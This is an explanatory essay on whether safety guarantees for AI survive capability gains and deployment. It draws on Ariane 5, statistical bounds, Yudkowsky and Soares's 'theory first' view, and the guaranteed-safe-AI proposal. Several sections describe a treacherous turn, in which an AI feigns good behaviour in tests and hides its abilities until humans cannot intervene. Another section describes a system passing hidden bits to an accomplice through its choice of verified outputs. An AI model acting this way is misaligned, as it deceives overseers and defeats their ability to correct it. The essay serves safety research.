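# Can theory guarantee that an AI system stays safe as it grows more capable and leaves the test environment?

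## What a safety guarantee is and what it has to survive

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a stated bound on how often or how badly the system can fail, together with the assumptions under which the bound holds. Engineers have long used such bounds for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can give one for an advanced AI system, because these systems keep gaining abilities and people use them in conditions far more varied than any test. A bound that holds for this year's model in a laboratory may fail once a more capable model is released on the open internet next year. Other branches of engineering have faced the same problem, and the loss of a rocket in 1996 is one of the best documented cases.

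On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit and its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where they had worked well. One software routine aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could restart an interrupted countdown without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, and the board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

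The routine calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 flights the number never came near that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the number exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer. The computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart.

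The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might overflow in a conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that the values were physically limited or that the margin was large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The tests also "were not sufficiently representative", according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings. The unit passed environmental tests harsher than anything expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, and the full-system simulations used software in its place.

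The good flight record and the engineering reasoning both failed because they depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, and the documents obscured that dependence. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits, which would have exposed the mismatch. This is why the definition of a safety guarantee includes the assumptions as well as the bound. The rocket engineers at least knew the new trajectory before launch, and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault. Developers of a general-purpose AI system don't know in advance what millions of users will ask of it.

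### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

The board could also read the source code, where it found the unprotected conversion alongside comparable ones that the programmers had protected. Most current AI systems contain no equivalent line of code, because programmers did not write their behaviour.

These systems are neural networks: layers of simple calculating units with connections between them, where each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break the making of one into four ingredients. There is an architecture, which fixes how the units connect; a dataset; a task, in the form of a score (the "loss") that measures how badly the network does on the data; and a learning rule. The weights start out as random numbers. The network produces outputs, the training program computes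 the loss, and it then works out for every weight which way a small change would push the loss. In its simplest form the learning rule is

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights toward lower loss, and η sets the step size. The program repeats this a very large number of times.

The first stage of training a leading model uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, called "post-training", for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. During training, the network develops internal features that no programmer specified. In an image model, for example, early layers may come to detect edges and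 later layers faces.

The programmers did write the architecture and the learning rule, which are compact and general, and would work equally well for training a helpful network or a harmful one. The difference lies in the weights, which anyone with access can inspect. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value, and that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". An engineer who knows that a variable has 16 bits can work out the largest value it will hold, but nobody can yet work out from billions of weights when a network will stop behaving well.

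### Four kinds of guarantee

Nobody can determine the limits directly, so researchers try to establish them in other ways, and "guarantee" now has four rather different meanings.

A **statistical bound** comes from sampling. If testers draw 1,000 requests at random from a fixed pool and see no failures, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate across the pool is below about 0.3 per cent. This requires independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) samples, meaning that testers draw each request separately from the same unchanging pool. *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support a guarantee about later draws from A but not about draws from barrel B, though they may still be useful evidence about B if the barrels are similar.

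Ariane's backup unit shows that independence matters as much as the unchanging source. If two units fail independently, each on one flight in a thousand, they will both fail on one flight in a million. But two units that run the same software on the same measurements will hit the same design error at almost the same moment, so the second adds almost no protection against it. The board criticised the whole programme for concentrating on random hardware faults, which a spare does protect against.

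A **proof relative to a model** shows by deduction that nothing a system can do in a world model violates a specification. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable. For example, one could prove that a program never alters a file outside its own folder, provided that the operating system enforces permissions as documented. The proof covers every case in the model, including those nobody has tried, but no cases outside it.

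An **asymptotic guarantee** holds in a limit, for example as training approaches its optimum. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), outlines one for an AI research assistant. Two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. If the rules make honesty the best strategy, and training has come close to the point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy, the assistant gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Further training during use should keep that fraction under a ceiling, ε. The argument also assumes that the models did not hold back good strategies during training, that neither can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and that human judgements reward correct answers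 reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues did not think that anyone could yet make a strong argument on this basis.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, for a level of confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator of a reactor, for example, might argue from its design, inspections and test results that it is fit to run. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper quotes a definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case can use any of the other three kinds as evidence, and Buhl and colleagues built theirs around the asymptotic one. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on safety cases for AI concentrates on release, whereas safety engineers start the case at the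 design stage and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

Guarantees also differ in which cases they cover. A worst-case bound holds for every case that the assumptions allow. An average-case claim describes typical behaviour and leaves room for exceptions, which is tolerable only if no single exception does much damage. Buhl and colleagues adopt a distinction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano between low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm, and high-stakes ones, where a handful can be disastrous. For low-stakes settings there is a formula. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before the developers retrain the system, and T the total number of time steps. With a perfect training objective, retraining during use can keep the total loss, relative to a fully aligned system, to the order of

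ρ × k × √T

Dividing the total loss by T gives an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero as the system keeps running. But the formula still allows a single decision to lose as much as ρ. That hardly matters if ρ is an hour of wasted computing, but if ρ is a catastrophe, only a worst-case bound is enough, however small the average becomes.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, concludes that nobody can yet provide strong quantitative assurance for the most capable AI systems. It presents the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors as the model to aim for.

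### Gaining abilities and leaving the test environment

A guarantee for an AI system has to survive two changes. One is capability gain, which means the system becomes able to do more, through more training, more computing power, new tools or a successor model. Most gains used to come from making models larger. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, so a system can become much more capable without getting larger.

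The other change is the move from a small test environment to the open world. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some models were trained on the test questions.

Either change can occur without the other. A developer can let a model reason for longer on each problem in the same sealed environment, which increases its abilities but leaves its surroundings unchanged. *Singapore Consensus 2026* gives an example of the reverse, in which a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers gains no new abilities but may be unsafe on streets full of other self-driving cars, because they do not drive exactly as people do. Often the two changes happen together, and one decision can cause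 both. When a developer connects a language model to a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, the system can do more and now acts on real websites and accounts, even though its weights may not have changed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use. Context change is a broader term for a change in a system's abilities, options or surroundings after which earlier good behaviour may no longer predict later behaviour. (Arbital uses the term only when results do turn from good to bad.) For example, an AI agent might receive exactly the same instruction that it handled well in testing, but be in a new context because it now has a password or can devise a plan that was beyond it before.

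The four kinds of guarantee stop holding under different conditions. A statistical bound no longer applies when the cases come from a different source or when a retrained model replaces the one the testers sampled. A proof can still hold after a large gain in ability if it covers every action available to the system, but it fails once the system gains an action or causes an effect that the world model omits. An asymptotic guarantee's conditions must be checked again after new training. Unfamiliar inputs also make that guarantee less reliable, which is why Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during use. A safety case needs new arguments whenever the system's application or operating environment differs from the one the case describes.

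### Five positions and four questions

Researchers who accept most of this still draw different conclusions. Some hold that theory must come first, because good behaviour in a weak or confined system is poor evidence of how a more capable, unconfined one will behave. Others believe that engineers can prove a system safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Another group is working towards a theory of training, hoping that regularities established on small networks will support guarantees for large ones. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations that produce a trained network's outputs, hope to explain a trained network well enough to bound what it will do. Some would do without a guarantee and have developers test systems, release them in small steps and correct what goes wrong.

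They disagree on four questions. The first is how far test results apply beyond the tests, since any sample is limited in size. The second is whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps, and whether safety keeps up. The case for small steps depends heavily on that answer. The third is whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in the open world, even for a system that can tell when someone is testing it. The fourth is whether anyone can trust theory in conditions where nobody has been able to check it, which is a problem especially for those who rely on theory.

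## The view that theory must come first

The main proponent of the view that theory must come first is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares hold that no amount of good behaviour in tests can make up for the lack of a theory of how AI systems work. They don't think anybody has that theory, and their institute spent years trying to build part of it.

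### The safety test and the con man

Much of the argument developed as a reply to John Danaher, a law lecturer at NUI Galway. Danaher had been reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that an AI system far more capable than people might cause human extinction. He considered the obvious response that developers could test the system rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaved well there. Arbital quotes this as Danaher's "safety test objection" and adds a similar objection about limited ability instead of confinement. In this version, a cautious engineer watches each system while it is weak and discards the ones that misbehave, so only benevolent systems become strong.

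Bostrom's answer was the treacherous turn. A system that can plan, and whose goals conflict with its makers', can work out that they will release it only if it behaves well. Its best plan is then to behave as a friendly system would until it is so strong that human opposition no longer matters. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) collects stranger versions from Bostrom's book. The system might hide part of its ability, or even invite its own shutdown because it predicts that the engineers will then build a similar system with similar goals.

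Danaher worried about the price of this answer, which seemed to mean that no amount of evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky replied that this is simply true of one kind of evidence. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would allow a con man to steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you ask him again and again for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over. An altruist would do that, but so would a con man. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs makes the point exact:

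odds of "safe" after a test = odds before × P(pass if safe) ÷ P(pass if deceptive)

If both probabilities are close to 1, the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and a thousand passed tests barely change the odds.

On this account, tests can still raise confidence that a system is safe, but only up to a limit. A developer might begin 60 per cent confident that a system is safe, with a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe in a way testing will expose and a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe but pretends perfectly to be safe. Passing enough tests would rule out the second possibility and raise her confidence to 60/70, or about 86 per cent, but further tests could not raise it any higher. The reply also works only if the pretender almost never slips. One that slips in a single test out of every hundred has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests, so a clean record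 would be about 20 times as likely from a safe system. Researchers have begun to measure how well real models can tell a test from real use.

In his 2015 paper, Danaher took the worry further by comparing Bostrom with sceptical theists, philosophers who defend belief in God against the argument from apparently pointless suffering. According to that argument, when a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire, its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "is" because a mind far above ours could have reasons we cannot understand. Bostrom also appeals to a superior mind to reject the step from "seems safe" to "is safe". Danaher had some sympathy for Bostrom's side, and thought the parallel might either reduce the position to absurdity or give a further reason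 to fear such systems.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because the two hidden motives are not equally easy to predict. It is easy to predict that a con man would cultivate a warm handshake, but nobody who started from the idea of a benevolent creator would have predicted malaria. Yudkowsky's doubt could also be answered, because the argument is about outward behaviour and evidence from inside the system could still count. A friend might advise you to do business only with entrepreneurs who have worn a thought recorder since birth, so that the record would include their first thought about how to fool thought recorders. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a permanent log of its internal processes that included the first intention to conceal anything.

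The filtering plan could also fail before deception becomes an issue. A less careful project may finish first, and a confined system can still affect the world through the people who observe it. Or perhaps no system will pass the filter. Arbital compares this to writing a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. No program passes, and eventually someone gets frustrated and lowers the standard.

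### Three ways for good behaviour to stop

Suppose an honest project does find a system that behaves well. *Context disaster*, the Arbital entry that contains this exchange, describes three ways the same system could later do harm. It illustrates them with an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, which is roughly what someone once proposed in a journal. While this AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its work well.

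The entry calls the first mechanism "more options, more problems". V is what people truly value, with zero as the value of never running the system, and U is the goal the system actually pursues. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | U (smiles) | V (true value) | When the system can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | from the start |
| Tell jokes | 6 | 4 | from the start |
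| Do users' tasks well | 10 | 8 | from the start |
| Give people heroin | 100 | −50 | later |
| Cover the planet with tiny model faces | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | later |

U and V put the three early policies in the same order, so the programmers could compare them for years and find nothing wrong. The system picks the policy with the highest U, and people get a V of 8. When the wider choice opens up, the same rule picks the model faces. If the programmers foresee that outcome and forbid it, the rule picks heroin, because a patch removes one bad option and leaves the preference that led to it. In plain notation, with "best" meaning the highest U the system has found a way to achieve:

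- programmers' early expectation of V, given the best early policy > 0
- system's early expectation of V, given the best early policy > 0
- system's later expectation of V, given the best later policy < 0

In the table these come to 8, 8 and −1,000. The system makes no factual mistake in the last line. It can predict that people will hate the outcome, but it selects according to U.

A treacherous turn reverses the sign of the middle line. The system already expects a bad final outcome while the programmers still expect a good one. This can happen only if the system can predict how the programmers will react. Suppose it can now administer heroin, but the programmers would notice and change its goal. Its plans cover a period when they can still intervene and a later one when they can't.

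| Plan | Smiles, period 1 | Smiles, period 2 | V, period 1 | V, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do tasks well throughout | 10 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Give heroin at once, then lose the goal | 100 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Do tasks well, then make model faces | 10 | 1,000,000 | 8 | −992 |

The third plan has by far the highest total U. Up to the end of period 1 it is identical to the first plan, with a V of 8, so the programmers, who expect a total of 16, have nothing to correct. A more detailed set of inequalities in the entry describes this situation, in which the system expects positive V in the short run and negative V in the long run.

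Waiting can be the better strategy even if the plan will probably fail. If failure in period 2 yields no smiles, waiting produces more expected smiles than giving out heroin immediately once the chance of success exceeds about 1 in 11,000. That figure depends heavily on my assumption that the goal counts smiles in the distant future fully and without limit. A system whose goal covered only period 1 would give out the heroin immediately, in full view.

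The third mechanism, "revving into the red", is odd internal behaviour that appears only when a system does more computation. For example, a system might judge theories of the universe by their simplicity. It acts sensibly while it has only enough computing power to consider ordinary theories. More computing power lets it consider theories in which far more is at stake, and if the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, tiny chances of enormous effects dominate its decisions. The entry gives no inequality for this mechanism, and its examples are far more speculative than the one about smiles.

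### When choosing the highest score goes wrong

The claim about wider options has a mathematical basis. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, as IBM found when it paid programmers by the line of code. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the law with a statistical effect. Imagine five actions that are each worth $10 and five that each lose $20. Your estimates of their value are unbiased, with a standard deviation of $2 for the first group and $100 for the second. If you choose the action with the highest estimate, you will pick a losing one about nine times in ten, because estimates in the second group are more likely to be far too high.

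It does not follow that selecting on an imperfect score always fails. Write U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V, and let both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions around zero. Then

expected V, given U = U × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(X))

If V and the error in U have equal variance, half of any high score comes from V. Measured in standard deviations of V, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random options has a U of about 4.6 and a V of about 2.3. The highest-scoring of a million has a U of about 6.9 and a V of about 3.4. A wider search increases the error, but people still get more of what they value. Arbital credits this observation to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and concedes that nobody had yet explained convincingly when the curse applies.

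Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, supplied part of the answer, which turns on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Suppose that X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and that V's tail is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the threshold t rises,

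expected V, given U ≥ t → expected V with no selection at all

and the whole gain disappears. To see why, let V be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance that X exceeds x be 1/x³. An error above 100 has a chance of one in a million. A V above 5 together with an error above 95 has a chance of about three in ten trillion. Almost every option that scores above 100 therefore does so through error alone, and its V is merely average. With two normal distributions it is the other way round: a score of 10 made up of two fives is about 70 billion times as likely as one made up entirely of error.

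Developers who train language models on human ratings usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not solve the problem. With the 1/x³ error above, a model could raise its average reward by more than 100 if one output in 10,000 scored over a million, and this would add only about 0.003 units of divergence. If V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, however, V grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty.

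Kwa and colleagues then examined one small and one medium-sized reward model (the networks that score outputs during such training) and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing dramatic. Using the best example 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence and raised reward by about 0.026. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that true performance does fall when training optimises too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that V and the error are not independent. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V, but is always zero when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from inside that range, so V stops rising however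 high U goes.

Independent error can make selection useless, but it can't push expected V below what it was without selection, because a higher V always raises the score. The inequality in *Context disaster* requires V to fall below zero, so the argument needs a stronger assumption, that the highest values of U occur where V is very low. The table of smiles has this property because a model face takes far fewer resources to make than a happy person. The assumption is plausible for smiles, but anyone making the argument has to defend it separately for each proxy.

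Arbital argues that even if the system treats U as an uncertain estimate of V and improves it by watching people, the programmers must still define what is being estimated, and they can get this wrong. Suppose they define human values by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as information about those values. Once it has scanned a brain and concluded that the definition favours giving people heroin, the shout tells it nothing new, and it no longer has that reason to be cautious.

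### Before and After

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot confidently close the gap by reproducing the dangerous situation in a laboratory. "Before" is the period in which no AI system can kill everyone, so people survive their mistakes. "After" begins when a system, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers must align the system Before, and their methods must work After, in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

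The supplement compares testing an AI to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of your town when you are thinking of making him dictator of your country. During the trial, the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up and deny him the real job. He can abuse his pretend power in front of them, but he never has the very different option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

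Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it really has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the experiment would then test a system weak enough to be fooled. Being told that it has a weapon also differs from building one and understanding it in detail. A researcher might respond that the fake and real opportunities put the system into nearly the same internal state, so its behaviour in one predicts its behaviour in the other. But this is a claim about how the system's mind works, and researchers cannot test it in the laboratory because the real opportunity never occurs there. Every simulation of this kind therefore relies on an untested theory of cognition. If the system has designed more capable successors, the researcher also needs a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

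Newtonian mechanics shows that a well-tested theory can fail badly outside the range where it was tested. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that, before anyone has discovered Newton's laws, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Scientists then discover the laws, confirm them in a thousand fields and ask for permission to launch. But the laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory does not explain. A regulator would have had to refuse the launch because of that drift, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

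The theory that failed in this example was one of the best ever produced, so the example counts against trusting theory beyond the tested range as well as against trusting tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as the designers of some space probes did, but only with robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think AI research lacks. Those who favour gradual progress dispute the sharp line between Before and After, and expect many smaller steps with a chance to learn from each.

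### The theory of agents that build their successors

The institute's research started from idealised agents, with goals and rules of reasoning that a mathematician could write down. One central question was whether an agent that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will keep its goals. If the answer were yes, mathematical induction would extend the guarantee through any number of capability gains. If the first generation has a property, and every generation that has it builds only successors that also have it, then all generations have it. Researchers say such a property "tiles", like a pattern repeated across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found that a theorem of logic blocks the most straightforward version of this argument.

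Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

1. The agent inspects the successor's design and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. The successor will meet situations that the agent has not examined, so the agent needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
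3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S.
4. The agent can therefore have its principle only for actions that T can already prove safe directly. If T endorsed the principle for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem is surprising but has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S". T can also check its proof of L, so it proves "T proves L", and hence S. T can formalize this argument, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S". From these two statements, T proves "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L and, by the first argument, S.

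In practice the agent would have to check each of its successor's actions in advance, which removes most of the point of building something more capable. One way to avoid this is to use a ladder of formal systems, each with an axiom that everything proved in the system below it is true. An agent on rung ten can then trust a successor on rung nine. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than its parent, and after ten generations no rungs are left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

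Another approach is to stop requiring proof. An agent that assigns probabilities can be 99 per cent confident in its successor's reasoning, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. The institute therefore needed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues at the institute published in 2016, treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A contract that pays a dollar if the trillionth digit of π is 7 might trade at 10 cents. A set of prices that changes over time counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

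Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that it eventually develops a form of self-trust that proof-based agents cannot have. Its present price for a claim, conditional on its later price being above 90 cents, will be roughly 90 cents or more. The guarantee is asymptotic, with no useful limit on how wrong the prices may be on any given day, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

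Even a complete tiling theorem would not settle which goal to give an agent, since an agent with the goal of producing smiles would reliably pass that goal on to every successor. The theory also assumes that the agent's goal and rules of reasoning can be inspected. In a trained neural network, whatever corresponds to them is somewhere among billions of weights and hard to find.

### From research to a call for a halt

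By the end of 2020 the institute had concluded that a newer research programme, begun in 2017, had made too little progress. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders still thought theory was necessary, but they had come to believe that it would arrive too late, if at all, while companies kept building more capable systems without it.

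*Before and After* gives another reason to doubt that regulators could manage the risk by approving good plans and rejecting bad ones. A realistic regulator, shown the Newtonian scientists' evidence, probably could not have told that it still had to refuse them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same difficulty with any future proposal for aligning a superintelligence, so they want humanity to "back off from the problem entirely".

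## The view that safety can be proved against a model of the world

Another group of researchers would rather prove things about an AI's decisions than develop a theory of the mind that makes them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The first author, David Dalrymple, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research and has since spent money on the idea.

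Supporters of this view take their standard from older branches of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers then developed a deeper theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. AI developers still rely mostly on trial and error. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

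### Three components and a gate

The plan puts a gate between an AI system and the world, and only outputs that pass verification get through. The gate has three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. Any proof relative to a model needs the first two. The verifier uses them to check the proposed output or controller, and tries to prove that the specification holds, or at least to bound the probability that it fails.

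The approach includes a world model because most of what people care about happens after the system produces its output. Without one, a developer can forbid a particular string of text or motor command, but can't express the requirement that nobody gets hurt.

The formal definition uses four symbols. The policy π is the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V calculates or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if

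V(π, m) lies in a permissible set

For instance, the number might be the probability that no patient receives an overdose, and the permissible set might be all values above 0.999999. The world model returns a *set* of distributions because modellers often can't say how likely something is. They can list the possibilities without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check every possibility.

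Dalrymple and colleagues ask for three things. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's assurance must be quantitative. The third requirement, by far the most demanding, is that the world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification, though it may be vague about those effects. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate, which means including more possibilities than can really occur.

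Each component can be more or less rigorous. The scale for world models starts with no model at all, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Standard tests and automated attacks are in the lower half, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

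Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots and for the software in medical devices. Nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law, like the smiles in the last section.

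### Why a stronger system need not break the proof

The proof is about the AI system's output, so it doesn't depend on how the system produced that output. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. Finding a plan that has a proof of safety may be extremely hard, but checking the proof is easy and takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. A more capable system is therefore an advantage, because it finds better plans and harder proofs without needing a larger checker.

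This also changes the problem of the treacherous turn, because the verifier checks the system's plan rather than its past behaviour. If the world model extends far enough into the future to cover the plan's outcome, and the specification forbids that outcome, the verifier rejects the plan at the outset, whatever the system's motives.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world can be easier to model than the network. They give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. They admit that in some domains the network could be easier to model. Proving things about the trained network itself is a separate project with its own difficulties.

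A clever system could still send hidden messages through its choice among the solutions that pass the gate. If 1,024 designs for a component all satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits to an accomplice or to another copy of the system. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, suggests requiring a second proof that no other solution satisfies the specification. The system can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

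She also limits the approach to systems that are dangerous enough to manipulate people or copy themselves onto other machines, but not capable enough to discover new physics by calculation alone and exploit it. A system above that level might know of effects that no human modeller could have included in the model.

### A water tank, from assumptions to certificate

A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. An AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Each minute it chooses an amount u to pump in, between 0 and 10 cubic metres, and the households draw off an amount d. If the tank holds x cubic metres now, then

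next level = x + u − d

The world model consists of this equation and the assumption that d is between 2 and 6 in every minute. It allows any sequence of draws within that range, so it covers human behaviour without predicting when people take showers. The specification is that the level stays between 20, below which the outlet pumps run dry, and 100, above which the tank overflows.

The verifier checks each proposed u against the worst draw in either direction:

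- if households draw 6, the level must not fall below 20, so u ≥ 26 − x
- if they draw only 2, it must not rise above 100, so u ≤ 102 − x

It must also show that a permitted action exists at every safe level the system can reach. At a level of 20 the system may pump anything from 6 to 10, and at 100 anything from 0 to 2. At every level in between, the two limits also allow some amount of pumping. So if the level is in range now, the system has a permitted action that keeps it in range a minute later. The certificate consists of the two inequalities and the induction, which shows that the level stays in range forever.

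If the AI system proposes an amount that fails the check, a backup rule takes over and pumps 10 when the level is below 50, and nothing otherwise. This rule satisfies both inequalities at every safe level. If ψ in the definition is the lowest probability of staying in range that the model allows, the verifier returns 1.

The certificate does not refer to how the AI system chose u, so the level would stay between 20 and 100 even if the town replaced the system with a far more capable one, or with one whose goal was to flood the high street.

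### When one assumption is false

Now suppose the AI system has learned to save electricity by keeping the tank nearly empty. The level is 21, and the system proposes to pump 5, the least the gate allows. That minute, the fire brigade opens the hydrants and the draw is 9. The level falls to 21 + 5 − 9 = 17, and the outlet pumps run dry.

The certificate still contains no mistake, and the proof will pass any recheck, because it is about a town where nobody ever draws more than 6. The AI system went to the edge of the permitted range to save electricity, not out of malice, and that is where a small error in the model does the most damage.

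A more cautious modeller would have assumed a wider range of draws. The table shows the effect at a level of 21.

| Assumed draw | Least the system may pump | Level after a draw of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 0 to 10 | 9 | 21 |
| 0 to 12 | no permitted amount | no certificate |

Planning under the second assumption uses some extra electricity, but the guarantee still holds during the fire. The third assumption also covers a burst main, but then no action can be certified, because a pump that delivers 10 can't keep up with a permanent draw of 12. Over-approximation makes a model safer, but if the model includes too many possibilities, no action can be proved safe.

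Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be wrong sometimes, so they want a monitor that compares events with the model's assumptions and hands control to a trusted backup when they don't match. In the tank, this works well if there is slack. If the level starts at 60 and the AI system is pumping 4, a draw of 9 takes the level to 55 and sets off the monitor. Under the backup rule, the level then drops to 46 but never falls below 41, even if the draw stays at 9. If the level is 21 instead, the alarm comes a minute too late.

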